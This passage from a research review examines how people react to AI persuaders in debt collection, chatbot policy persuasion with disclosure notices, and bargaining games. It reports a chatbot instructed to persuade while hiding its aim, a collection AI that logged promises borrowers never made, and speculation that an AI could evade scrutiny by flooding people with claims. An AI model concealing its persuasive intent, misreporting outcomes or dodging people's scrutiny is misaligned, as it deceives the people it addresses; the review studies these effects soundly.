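The permanent AI's shortfall started small because the AI also made most of the early calls to borrowers just above the 300-yuan line, so the two groups were treated similarly at first. In the randomised experiment, the shortfall grew to 12 points by the fifth day, then shrank quickly when people took over the calls.

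Some of the missing money came in later. For debts that stayed with the AI, almost half of the 9-point shortfall at one month had disappeared after a year, partly because the AI kept calling almost twice a day long after human collectors had eased off. The AI therefore both reduced and delayed compliance. But the delay isn't evidence that borrowers slowed down defensively, since they may have put off paying because they felt less pressure, without suspecting any manipulation.

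The recorded calls show that the difference began on the first day of calling. Among borrowers who answered, those called by the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those called by a human, and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Among those who promised, borrowers who had promised the AI were 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who had promised a human.

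Four days of AI calls had a small but lasting effect on borrowers. Humans made all the calls after that, but a year later these borrowers had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment than the others. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the one due twelve months later.

Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak first call would cause lasting losses. They looked at borrowers who first heard from a human on a weekend, when calls work less well, or from an inexperienced human caller. In both cases the early losses disappeared, within days for most borrowers. They conclude that AI contact may do a special kind of damage, but note that even the weak human callers were far better than the AI. A human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

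### Why action might suffer more than belief

AI can change behaviour as well as attitudes. Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises, found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and actual behaviour about equally. AI was weaker only at changing what people intended to do. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised more money than professional canvassers did, though donors had not been told which they were talking to. The contrast between sliders and sales therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on AI persuasion, and the penalty in the phone experiments needs a more specific explanation.

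One possible explanation is that people may act on their doubts about AI only when they have something to lose, as they do when repaying a loan but not when agreeing with an argument about geoengineering. The debt study gives this some support. Among borrowers with good credit scores, who probably needed little more than a reminder, the permanent AI's shortfall shrank to about 2 points. Among those with poor credit scores, for whom repaying was presumably harder, the shortfall kept growing for a month and remained the largest after a year. But this doesn't explain the sales experiment well, because customers there were turning down an attractive offer, and disclosure reduced sales far more than their potential losses alone would predict.

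The debt study also suggests that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. Borrowers who made a promise to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to pay that day than borrowers who spoke to it and made none. For human callers the difference was 25 points, about twice as large. Borrowers chose whether to promise, however, and those who did may have intended to pay anyway. The AI also sometimes recorded promises that nobody had made. A research assistant who read 100 of the promises it recorded found that only 84 were real. Such errors could explain only a small part of the gap between the AI and human callers.

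This kind of obligation may matter less to institutions. A bank's credit committee doesn't approve a loan because it would be embarrassed to let the applicant down. But obligation may matter when an official has informally promised the applicant an answer by Friday, since a promise to a bot might be easier to break.

Better technology should remove some of the penalty, but probably not all of it. The debt collector's scripts were crude by current standards, and its most successful upgrade raised collections over the first days by 3 percentage points, against a total shortfall of 12. In the sales experiment, the bot's ability can't have caused the fall in purchases, because the same bot matched proficient workers when customers didn't know what it was. People's expectations of bots may have changed since 2019, and the milder reaction of customers with AI experience fits that. But familiarity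 may not be enough, since the Covid study found a large penalty among participants who had all used chatbots before.

The evidence counts most clearly against the explanation that people simply hang up. Luo and colleagues found that their result held after they accounted for hang-ups. In the debt study, AI and human calls were about equally likely to end within the first ten seconds, so borrowers did not hang up as soon as they heard a synthetic voice. They did talk for less time and promise less on the AI calls. The experiments on belief are also consistent with this. In the study by Boissin and colleagues, more people dropped out when they thought they were talking to an expert (47.5%) than when they knew it was an AI (42.7%).

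The data can't show how much it matters that the calls were unsolicited. In all three field studies, a company called people who were busy with something else, while participants in the belief experiments had signed up and were paid for their time. An unwanted call can't explain the penalty by itself, because the comparison groups received unwanted calls too. But it may make the label more harmful, because someone already looking for a reason to end a call is more likely to use the fact that the caller is a bot than someone who has agreed to a meeting.

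The studies of action and the studies of belief differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference produced the gap. An experiment could show this if one current AI made the same case to everyone, told a random half that it was an AI, and then asked everyone for both an opinion and a real payment. The experiment would also need to vary who starts the conversation. Developers apply to planning offices and borrowers apply to banks, so these institutions expect requests and have a duty to answer them. A sales call is therefore a poor model for how they would treat an AI.

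## Why do people resist once they see that someone is trying to persuade them?

People who notice a persuasion attempt seem to resist mainly by looking for flaws in the argument and asking what the persuader wants. Anger at being pushed seems to matter less, at least when little is at stake. An AI label usually has little effect because people learn from it that they are talking to an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve.

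Consumer researchers attribute resistance to what people know about persuaders' tactics. Social psychologists have attributed it to a dislike of pressure and to the arguments people prepare when they know what is coming. These explanations differ on whether resisting takes time, so they lead to different predictions about how long people take to decide.

### Seeing a remark as a tactic

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders. *Persuasion knowledge* is the set of beliefs about persuaders' aims and tactics that people use to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, a shopper who has met many sales assistants knows that they say "only two left" to hurry her.

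In the model, someone facing a persuader draws on knowledge of the topic, of the persuader and of persuasion itself. Suppose a developer's AI tells a planning officer that the next town approved a similar building in three weeks. She can use her knowledge of the topic to judge whether the two buildings are alike, and her knowledge of the developer to judge whether it usually gets its facts right. She also knows, from what she has learned about persuasion, that people often mention a faster office to embarrass a slower one.

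Friestad and Wright argue that a remark changes its meaning once the listener sees it as a tactic. When the officer sees the developer's remark about another town this way, she also learns that the developer wants her to hurry and may have a reason for that. The remark may still be true, but she now has to assess the developer's motives as well, and she may ask a question that would not otherwise have occurred to her, such as whether the other building stood on a flood plain.

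People can cope with a persuader without resisting. If the officer wants the building too, she may go along with a tactic she sees through. She uses tactics herself when she wants the developer to pay for a footpath. According to the study notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, people judge a tactic by whether it is appropriate as well as whether it works. Recognising a fair tactic might therefore reassure them, and *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using persuasion knowledge led people to find a persuader more credible. The officer may know that the developer paid for an independent traffic survey to win her over and still think better of the developer for it.

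People usually react less favourably when they see that someone is trying to persuade them. In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi note that in most studies persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and think less of what marketers did, although results varied considerably. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers on notices that a company had paid for content. The notices increased persuasion knowledge and resistance, made the content less credible, and lowered people's opinion of the brand.

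Nearly all this research is about marketing. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge in terms of consumers and marketers. Shoppers who get a bad impression can buy something else, but a planning officer who gets one still has to give the developer an answer.

People don't always use their knowledge of persuasion. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that consumers use it when they infer that a salesperson may have a motive to persuade them. They are more likely to use it when such a motive comes to mind easily and they have attention to spare. For example, a customer who knows that the sales assistant earns commission will readily doubt a compliment about a coat, while one who is busy working out whether she can afford the coat may simply enjoy the compliment.

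A skilled AI could make both conditions harder to meet. It can avoid sounding like a sales pitch, and it can keep people busy. The AI that beat elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues presented many factual claims very quickly, and people trying to follow them all may not stop to ask why it chose those claims. But people might also come to recognise this as a tactic. The experiments tested neither possibility.

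### Disliking the pressure

*Reactance* is the urge to resist that people have when they feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. In *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), Knowles and Linn summarise it as follows. People who sense that someone is limiting their choices feel uncomfortable and want to reassert their freedom. They may like the forbidden option more than before, or find a way to take it. The reaction is stronger when the freedom is important to them and when the demand is blunt or arbitrary, and weaker when the request is polite and indirect.

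Reactance therefore depends on feeling pushed rather than on seeing through a tactic, which makes it a poor defence against a skilled persuader. An officer who hears "you must sign by Friday" may refuse because she dislikes taking orders, without thinking about the building at all. But a courteous AI that keeps saying the choice is hers gives her little to react against, even if it is much more persuasive.

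Very strong pressure may also overcome resistance. Knowles and Linn describe later work by Brehm and Kathleen Fuegen in which weak threats to freedom seemed to cause no reactance, and very strong threats seemed to overcome it. This doesn't show that people would stop resisting a superhuman persuader, because pressure isn't the same as a good argument, but it is a reason not to assume that resistance keeps growing with the persuader's power.

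Knowles and Linn distinguish reactance from scrutiny, which means examining each point of a proposal more carefully. Scrutiny exposes weak arguments but also makes people appreciate strong ones. A person or institution that reads an AI's submission more closely may take longer and still agree with it.

### Knowing what is coming

Other experiments test *forewarning*, which means telling people about a persuasive message before they receive it. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled these experiments, most of which date from the 1960s and 1970s. The messages argued against participants' existing views, and the warning came at most 15 minutes beforehand.

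Across 17 comparisons, participants who received a warning and a message changed their minds less than those who received the same message without a warning (average *d* = −0.38, interval −0.48 to −0.28). A typical warned person would be less persuaded than about 65 of 100 unwarned people. Warned participants changed their minds less in 14 of the 17 comparisons.

The warning weakened the messages but probably did not cancel them. In seven comparisons, participants who got both the warning and the message ended up slightly closer to the persuader's view than people who got neither (*d* = 0.21). But the results varied a lot, and when Wood and Quinn allowed for differences between the studies, the interval around the effect included zero.

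The effect of a warning depended on whether the issue mattered to people. Six experiments varied this, mostly by telling students that a new university policy, such as compulsory final exams, would start either soon or years later. When the issue had immediate consequences, the warning reduced persuasion by 0.92. When it didn't, the effect was −0.01, which is practically nothing. An official who must answer for a decision has something at stake, so a warning should affect her more than it would affect someone chatting about a distant policy.

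Warnings also seem to work by making people think. In three experiments, participants who did an unrelated task between the warning and the message changed their minds about as much as people who had received no warning. Chen and colleagues ran two of these experiments in 1992, and among students who were not distracted by a task, the warning reduced persuasion by about 1.5 standard deviations. An effect that large from groups of 20 and 40 people is probably an overestimate, but the contrast with the distracted students is hard to explain if resistance needs no thought.

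Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied those thoughts directly in 1977. According to Wood and Quinn, people who knew a message was coming on an issue they cared about thought of objections to it and reasons for their own view before it arrived. In both of Petty and Cacioppo's experiments, warned participants who had written down their thoughts moved away from the speaker's position. After the message, they disagreed with that position by about three quarters of a standard deviation more than people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

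Across all the studies, a delay between the warning and the message did not reliably increase resistance. But in the three studies that compared a delay with no delay on issues that mattered to participants, a wait of two to ten minutes increased resistance by 0.34. Wood and Quinn conclude that extra time lets people prepare but does not motivate them to do so.

The kind of warning also seems to affect how much time people need to prepare to resist. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned people either ten minutes before a message or just before it. A warning that the speaker intended to persuade them reduced persuasion in both cases. A warning that gave only the speaker's topic and position reduced it only with the ten-minute delay. One plausible reason is that people who know a speaker's position need time to think of objections,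 whereas people who know the speaker intends to persuade them can listen critically at once.

A warning can have the opposite effect before the message arrives. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had, on average, already moved towards the persuader's view (*d* = 0.37). The shift was 0.71 when they expected an expert and about zero when they expected someone like themselves. It was 0.88 when they had heard that earlier audiences found the message persuasive.

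Wood and Quinn think people who expect a message to persuade them agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. This agreement is shallow, since it disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message. It did not occur on issues that mattered to people, where a warning made them more opposed.

An AI known for beating expert debaters is the kind of persuader that people in the experiments agreed with most in advance. People with little at stake might therefore concede something before the AI has made its case. If they signed something at that point, it would be harder to undo than a change of opinion. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured only opinions.

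### Where the explanations differ

The table compares the three explanations. The last column is an inference, because these researchers mostly measured opinions and did not time decisions.

| Explanation | What sets off resistance | Does it take time to think? | Likely effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge | Noticing a motive or a tactic | It takes attention, but sometimes little time | Longer if the person checks, shorter if they dismiss a familiar trick |
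| Reactance | Feeling pushed | No | Shorter if the person refuses outright |
| Counterarguing after a warning | Expecting an argument on something that matters | Yes | Longer |

The forewarning experiments count somewhat against reactance. If reactance caused the resistance, telling people that a speaker intends to change their minds should produce more of it than telling them the speaker's topic and position, because it threatens their freedom more. But Wood and Quinn found almost the same resistance to both kinds of warning (−0.45 and −0.42). The effect of distraction also counts somewhat against reactance, since distraction should matter little if people were just refusing to give in to pressure.

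But the evidence is indirect. Few experimenters asked participants how they felt, so Wood and Quinn had to infer motives from changes in opinion. Fukada, one of the few who did ask, found in 1986 that people who knew of the speaker's intent worried more about manipulation. Hass and Grady found that a warning of this intent works immediately, so the reaction may also need little thought. Wood and Quinn say that a proper test of reactance would need new experiments.

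### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both thoughts and feelings, using a current AI. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a GPT-5.6 chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this aim.

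Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which said that they were about to talk to a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third saw the same card with an added disclosure of intent. The disclosure warned them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions. It also said that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions, and that it had been instructed not to mention its aim. This group's banner showed the warning about changing their opinion throughout the chat. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its approach.

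Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for where people started, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues, but the statistical model makes such agreement more likely because it pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average.

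Participants also answered questions about the conversation and the campaign behind the chatbot. These are the model's estimates for someone who started out neutral on the policy, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | No notice | AI label | Label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of a persuasion attempt | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Argued back or looked for flaws | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Partner tried to manipulate me | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
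| Anger | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| The campaign's methods are acceptable | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| The campaign deserves a penalty | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

Awareness of persuasion increased the most, relative to how much the answers varied (*d* = 0.49 compared with the label alone). *Counterarguing*, or looking for flaws in a message or arguing against it while receiving it, also increased (*d* = 0.31), as did the sense of manipulation (*d* = 0.36). But even people who had read the chatbot's instructions disagreed slightly, on average, that it had tried to manipulate them. They seem to have distinguished persuasion with facts from manipulation.

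Anger hardly changed. It was 0.13 points higher than in the label group, which could be chance, and 0.15 points higher than in the group that saw no notice, which is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Most people in every group were not angry at all. If reactance had caused most of the resistance, we would expect more anger. But the conversation gave people little to be angry about, because they lost nothing by disagreeing and could leave after two rounds. An official facing a deadline and an insistent AI might react differently.

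People who saw the intent disclosure also disagreed more openly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched the chats for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced". They found such phrases in the messages of 15.5% of participants who saw the intent disclosure, 7.5% of those who saw the label and 7.1% of those who saw no notice. People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages, but not nearly enough to explain why the rate doubled.

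People who saw the intent disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and were more willing to call such an organisation untrustworthy or say that the public should hold it accountable. On average, though, they still considered the methods acceptable. The AI label alone had no such effect, so a developer that reveals its AI's instructions may lose some goodwill that it would keep if it disclosed only that it uses AI. An office that thinks less of the developer might then look more closely at its next application too.

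### Why the AI label added nothing

Even without the label, people knew they were talking to an AI. After the chat, 98% of those who had seen no label said they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. Of those who did see the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly.

A small difference between groups can mean only that the experiment was too small to detect a larger one. To rule this out, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that a difference below 3.7 points would be too small to matter, and their test excluded anything larger. The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to 2, so it probably changed the chatbot's effect by no more than a sixth.

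People may still care whether they are talking to an AI. A label can't make a difference between two groups that both know they are. In the Covid study by Ballot and colleagues, the comparison group believed they were talking to a person, and the AI persuaded people much less when they knew it was an AI. A label may therefore matter more when an AI writes letters or emails that could have come from a person.

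Most people also had some idea of the chatbot's aim without the intent disclosure. Those who saw no notice rated their awareness of a persuasion attempt at 4.63, slightly above the middle of the scale. Yet stating the aim halved the chatbot's effect. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's view that a motive has to come to mind easily. The banner kept the chatbot's motive visible as it presented fact after fact, so people did not have to work it out.

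The result suggests that EU law requires the less useful of the two notices for chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's political advertising rules, which require adverts to name their sponsors. They would add the chatbot's intent and instructions to the AI label. They also want the notices to be binding and open to audit, because usually the only party that knows the instructions has a reason to misrepresent them.

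### What people were reacting to

The intent disclosure told people several things, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People learned that the chatbot was trying to change their minds, which side it was on, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its aim. Some of the resistance may have been to this secrecy. Participants who saw the intent disclosure did feel slightly more deceived than those who saw the label (2.02 against 1.74 on the seven-point scale). An AI that openly represents a developer has no hidden aim, and a planning officer doesn't need a notice to know that it is seeking her approval. She might be on her guard from the start, and a formal disclosure might change little.

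The order of the questions also makes the cause uncertain. Participants rated their counterarguing after rating the policy a second time, so someone who noticed that their opinion had barely moved could have concluded that they had been arguing back. The disagreement in the chats is better evidence because people wrote it before giving their final opinion. But only a tenth of all participants used any of the phrases, so this disagreement can't account for the whole effect.

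Some people barely noticed the disclosure, and only 79% of those who saw it remembered it correctly at the end. If it had no effect on the others, it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who remembered it. The choice of issues may also have limited the disclosure's effect. Participants rated their issue's importance at about 43 out of 100, and Wood and Quinn found that warnings have the most effect when people have something at stake. On the other hand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so there was more persuasion for the disclosure to reduce than there would be on most topics.

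### The persuasion that remained

Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved 6.3 points towards its position. Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so part of that shift may come from answering the same questions twice. Still, the result agrees with the forewarning experiments, in which a warning also seemed to weaken persuasion without stopping it.

The most likely reason is that the chatbot gave people good information. An automated check found 12,681 factual claims in the conversations and rated 95.7% of them as accurate. People who saw the intent disclosure gave this evidence less weight, even though they stayed longer and so each received about nine claims, compared with eight for people who saw no notice.

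Resisting persuasion therefore doesn't necessarily improve people's judgment. People who discount accurate facts because of who supplies them can end up further from the truth. But they may also be right to discount them, because a chatbot told to argue for one side can mislead people by leaving out true facts that favour the other. The experiment measured how much people's opinions changed, not whether they improved.

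How people react to intent disclosures will probably change as they see more of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect may weaken as users get used to the notice. Friestad and Wright's model also allows for the effect to strengthen, because people build persuasion knowledge through experience. A planning officer who deals with the same AI every week may stop reading the notice, but she will also learn how that AI argues and what it tends to leave out.

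## Do suspicious counterparts take longer to decide?

Few researchers have measured how long suspicious people take to decide, and the delays they found were small enough to be due to chance. Suspicion makes people look for more information, which ought to take time. But in buying and bargaining experiments, wary people have mostly either refused or agreed at about the usual pace and given the other side less.

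A suspicious counterpart can respond in three ways: by scrutinising the proposal, refusing it, or offering worse terms. For example, a planning officer who doubts the motives of a developer's AI can order a second traffic survey and decide weeks later. She can also reject the application the same afternoon, or approve it on the usual date with two floors fewer than the developer wanted. Only scrutiny makes the decision slower, although the developer loses the building if she refuses and loses money if she approves fewer floors.

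### Suspicion as suspended judgement

Schwarz and Lee (2019) cite the psychologist Steven Fein, whose work in 1996 linked suspicion to an extensive search for information.

Suppose the developer's AI offers to pay for a playground. The developer may want to be a good neighbour, to hurry the officer, or to distract her from the drains. As long as the officer considers all three motives possible, she has a reason to ask questions. If she learns something that makes two of them unlikely, she can reach a firm view quickly.

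Sinaceur (2010), in *Suspending judgment to create value*, compared suspicion with settled distrust in four experiments. In the first, suspicious participants consciously considered more motives than participants who either trusted or distrusted the other person. In the second, suspicious participants were more willing to seek information.

In the other two experiments, participants negotiated in pairs. Negotiators can make a deal worth more to both sides by finding out what each cares about most. For example, a developer might give up a car park it hardly needs in return for an extra floor. Pairs with one suspicious and one trusting negotiator achieved more together than pairs of two trusting or two suspicious negotiators. The suspicious negotiator's search for information helped explain why the mixed pairs did better than two trusting negotiators.

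*Low Trust in Negotiations Can Lead to High Gains* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment with 160 MBA students, who played recruiters and job candidates meeting for the first time. Pairs with low trust achieved up to 15% more joint value than others, probably because they asked more questions and assumed less. Wariness on both sides helped in this experiment, whereas pairs in which both negotiators were suspicious did worse in Sinaceur's. Low trust may not be the same as suspicion, which could explain the difference. In what appears to be a summary of the same study, Nanyang Technological University (2025) advises executives who negotiate with strangers to test their assumptions and avoid agreeing too early.

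That is advice to slow down, but the results cover questions asked and value created, not time. Questions can even save time if they settle something that would have delayed the deal. How long they take also depends on the other side's answers. An AI can answer a planning officer's questions in seconds, so her scrutiny will take long only if she wants to confirm the answers elsewhere.

### Buyers who doubted the seller

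In *Cynicism in negotiation*, Ert, Creary and Bazerman (2014) recorded decision times in a game between buyers and sellers. The seller drew two cards from a pack numbered 1 to 100 and offered both for $5. The buyer would receive five cents for every point on the cards but could see only the lower one, which the researchers had fixed at 40. The two cards were worth about $5.53 on average, so a buyer who ignored what the seller said and cared only about average earnings should have bought them.

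In the first study, 79% of buyers bought from a computer that sent no messages, but only 45% bought from a human seller who had a minute to persuade them by text. In the second study, where every seller was human, 75% of buyers who received no messages bought, compared with 55% of those who received them. So the attempt to persuade seems to have put buyers off, rather than the seller being human. The evidence is modest, because the second study had only 86 buyers and the researchers used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

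Among the 42 buyers who received messages, those who thought the seller untrustworthy tended to take longer to decide. The correlation was 0.26, so trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in decision time. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 9% of the time.

This is weak evidence of defensive slowing. Ert and colleagues recorded decision times as a sign of buyers' confidence, and a slow buyer may have been unsure about the gamble rather than suspicious of the seller. Buyers also judged the seller only after deciding, so those who hesitated may have concluded from their own hesitation that something about the seller bothered them. Ert and colleagues give no times for buyers who received no messages, so we can't tell whether persuasion slowed buyers as a group.

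Refusal was the bigger response, and it cost buyers money. When sellers named the value of the hidden card, they told the truth about 90% of the time. Even when a seller truthfully named a card that made the deal profitable, only 7 of 13 buyers bought. Buyers who heard a value would have earned about 40 cents more on average if they had believed it.

The buyers could not check what the seller told them, though, because the hidden card was not revealed until they had decided. One buyer asked the seller, "why should I believe you?" Suspicion had little chance to lead to scrutiny because the buyers had only the seller's messages to examine, whereas a planning officer who doubts a claim about traffic can have someone count the cars.

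The computer in the first study sold well, but it did not try to persuade anyone, and no buyer faced a computer that did. If buyers were reacting to persuasion, an AI that makes a sales pitch should meet much the same doubts as the human sellers did, and its makers may not expect this. Of the 44 sellers who could not send messages, 34 said they would have liked to.

### Bargaining with an AI when waiting is expensive

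*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compared how soon people reached agreement with humans and with an AI. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of a bargaining game, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. They knew whether they were playing against a person or the AI.

In each round, two players had up to three stages to agree on how to divide 100 points. The first player proposed a split. If the second player rejected it, the second player made a proposal, and if the first player rejected that, the first player made a final one. If the second player rejected the final proposal, both got nothing. At each new stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the second player's lost 60%, so 50 points for the second player were worth 50 in the first stage, 20 in the second and 8 in the third.

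The game had three versions. In the first, people played each other. In the second, they played an AI whose points went to nobody. In the third, they also played an AI, but each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against someone else, so the points people gave their AI opponent could go to another participant.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose points could go to a person |
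|---|---|---|---|
| Average stage reached (no deal counts as 4) | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average stage, counting deals only | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| First offers that people rejected | 11.5% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Average first offer that people made | 41.7 points | 38.2 points | 38.3 points |

Fu and colleagues predicted that people would agree sooner with each other than with an AI, but found no significant difference. The average stage was slightly lower with the AI, but that result depends on counting rounds without a deal as a fourth stage. The third row of the table, calculated from their counts, leaves those rounds out, and it shows people settling slightly sooner with each other. As with the wary counterparts in the invented example of ten requests, an average that mixes approvals with refusals can give the wrong impression of who agrees sooner.

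Players were also more likely to resolve a dispute with the AI whose points went to nobody. When they failed to agree with it in the first stage, they settled in a later stage in 33 of 38 rounds. When two people failed to agree in the first stage, 11 of 15 rounds ended with nothing for either player. One reason is that the AI made more generous counteroffers, giving away 58 points on average, compared with 27 for people who had rejected another person's offer.

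A later stage also doesn't always mean that a person hesitated. In the second version of the game, roughly half the delay came from the AI, which rejected 20 of the 130 first offers it received, while people rejected 18 of the 130 it made.

The third version of the game gives a clearer result about people. Agreement came significantly earlier when the AI's points could benefit someone, and all of the increase in first-stage agreement came from human responders. They accepted 127 of the AI's 130 first offers, up from 112, while the AI's own acceptances hardly changed. The AI offered 40 points almost every time in both versions, so people were not responding to better offers.

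Turning down an unfair split normally punishes whoever proposed it, and participants probably rejected fewer offers because they were reluctant to do that at another person's expense. The payment rule also meant that participants' own bargaining determined their pay only half the time. That should have made it cheaper to reject an offer out of annoyance, so it can't easily explain why they rejected fewer.

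An AI that acts for a developer always represents someone who gains from a deal, and officials would probably not show a property company the consideration that these participants showed each other. The experiment is also better evidence about fairness than about suspicion, because the AI sent only numbers, so participants had no claims to doubt.

People instead offered the AI less. Their average first offer to it was 3.5 points lower than to a human, and was still lower when the points could go to a person. They mostly got the deal they wanted without waiting, which is the third response, agreement at the usual pace but on worse terms for the AI.

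### The price of an AI label

The AI in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* behaved differently from a person, so its effect on timing is hard to isolate. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by using only human players and telling participants that some players were AI. The sample was 2,234 Americans in 776 groups of three.

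Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels, and had up to two minutes per round to divide 12 points. Players proposed splits by moving around a grid on the screen and could not communicate in any other way. Any two of the three could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A deal became final after players had held it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing at the end.

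In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled human. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When a player faced one opponent with each label, the opponent labelled AI also got a smaller first offer. Players labelled human offered that opponent an average of 2.4 points and offered the opponent labelled human 3.3.

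Godazgar and colleagues calculate that 29% of the gap in earnings came from players labelled AI being left out of deals, which is a form of refusal. The other 71% came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds.

It was also about as large when the instructions said the AI was deciding on behalf of a human (14.8 pence, against 16.0 for an independent AI). This is consistent with the finding from Osaka that people settle sooner when a person benefits, because there, too, the human beneficiary did not lead people to offer the AI more, but only made them readier to accept what it proposed. A developer's AI may therefore gain more from acting on a person's behalf when it makes the first proposal than when it waits for one.

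Godazgar and colleagues recorded the time of every move but did not compare how long groups with different labels took to agree. For deals that included all three players, the time can be roughly estimated from the payments. The average player in these deals got four points, which were worth 102 pence at the start of the round and lost 0.85 pence every second. In groups where every label was human, these deals paid 85.2 pence on average, which is 16.8 pence less than the starting value, so they took about 20 seconds to reach.

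| Players labelled AI, out of three | Average time to a three-player deal |
|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds |
| One | 19 seconds |
| Two | 22 seconds |
| Three | 23 seconds |

Groups with all-AI labels thus took between three and four seconds longer than groups with all-human labels. Given the margins of error in the payments, the true averages could lie between 17 and 23 seconds for the all-human labels and between 21 and 26 for the all-AI labels. These ranges overlap, and chance could explain the difference. The calculation also leaves out deals between two players, which made up about 42% of the total.

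Excluding the compulsory ten-second wait, bargaining took about 13 seconds instead of 10, which is a large relative delay if it is real. People made every decision in every group, so the behaviour of an actual AI can't have caused the delay.

But players may have taken longer because they were holding out for a bigger share, rather than because they suspected manipulation. People opened with lower offers to players they thought were AI, and a low first offer leaves more to haggle over. Provisional deals also broke down more often between two players labelled AI (18.0%) than between two labelled human (13.4%).

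### When people refuse and when they settle

Refusal was common in the card game and rare in the others, probably mainly because players had less to lose by refusing in the card game. A buyer who turned down the cards kept the $5 and gave up a gamble worth 53 cents on average. In the three-player game, a group that failed to agree lost everything, and this happened to fewer than one player in 300 per round. Players could safely turn down an AI only when someone else was available to deal with, and then the label affected their choice. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, it was with the human 63% of the time.

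Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which many participants preferred a human bargaining opponent to an AI, even when choosing the human cost them money. They also cite Borthakur and colleagues (2025), who found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. In Osaka, people rejected unfair first offers from the AI and from humans at about the same rate overall. In the last five rounds, however, they were more likely to accept such offers from the AI, perhaps because by then they no longer took them personally.

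*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had MBA students studying negotiation at an American business school bargain by text with language models, once over the price of a property and once over a job offer. About 92% of the sessions ended in a deal. The negotiations were coursework, so students had little to gain from walking away, and the limit of six rounds left little room to stall.

In another experiment, *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) told 82 people they were dividing antiques and records with either a human or an AI, although the opponent followed the same script in both cases. Those told it was an AI lied about as often and scored about as well as the others, but felt less emotionally engaged. A sample of 82 could easily miss a gap the size of the one Godazgar and colleagues found, and the paper does not report how long participants took.

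Outside the laboratory, the borrowers whom an AI called about late payments took longer to pay, but they may have felt less pressure. The British participants who had read a chatbot's instructions talked with it for longer, which looks more like scrutiny.

A counterpart's response therefore seems to depend partly on what the situation allows. People scrutinise when there is something to find out, refuse when they can do without the deal, and push for better terms when they need a deal and can bargain over it. A planning officer can investigate almost anything in an application but usually needs a reason to reject it. She is therefore more likely to scrutinise than the players in any of these games, and she may give the developer less by attaching conditions to the approval.

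### From minutes to months

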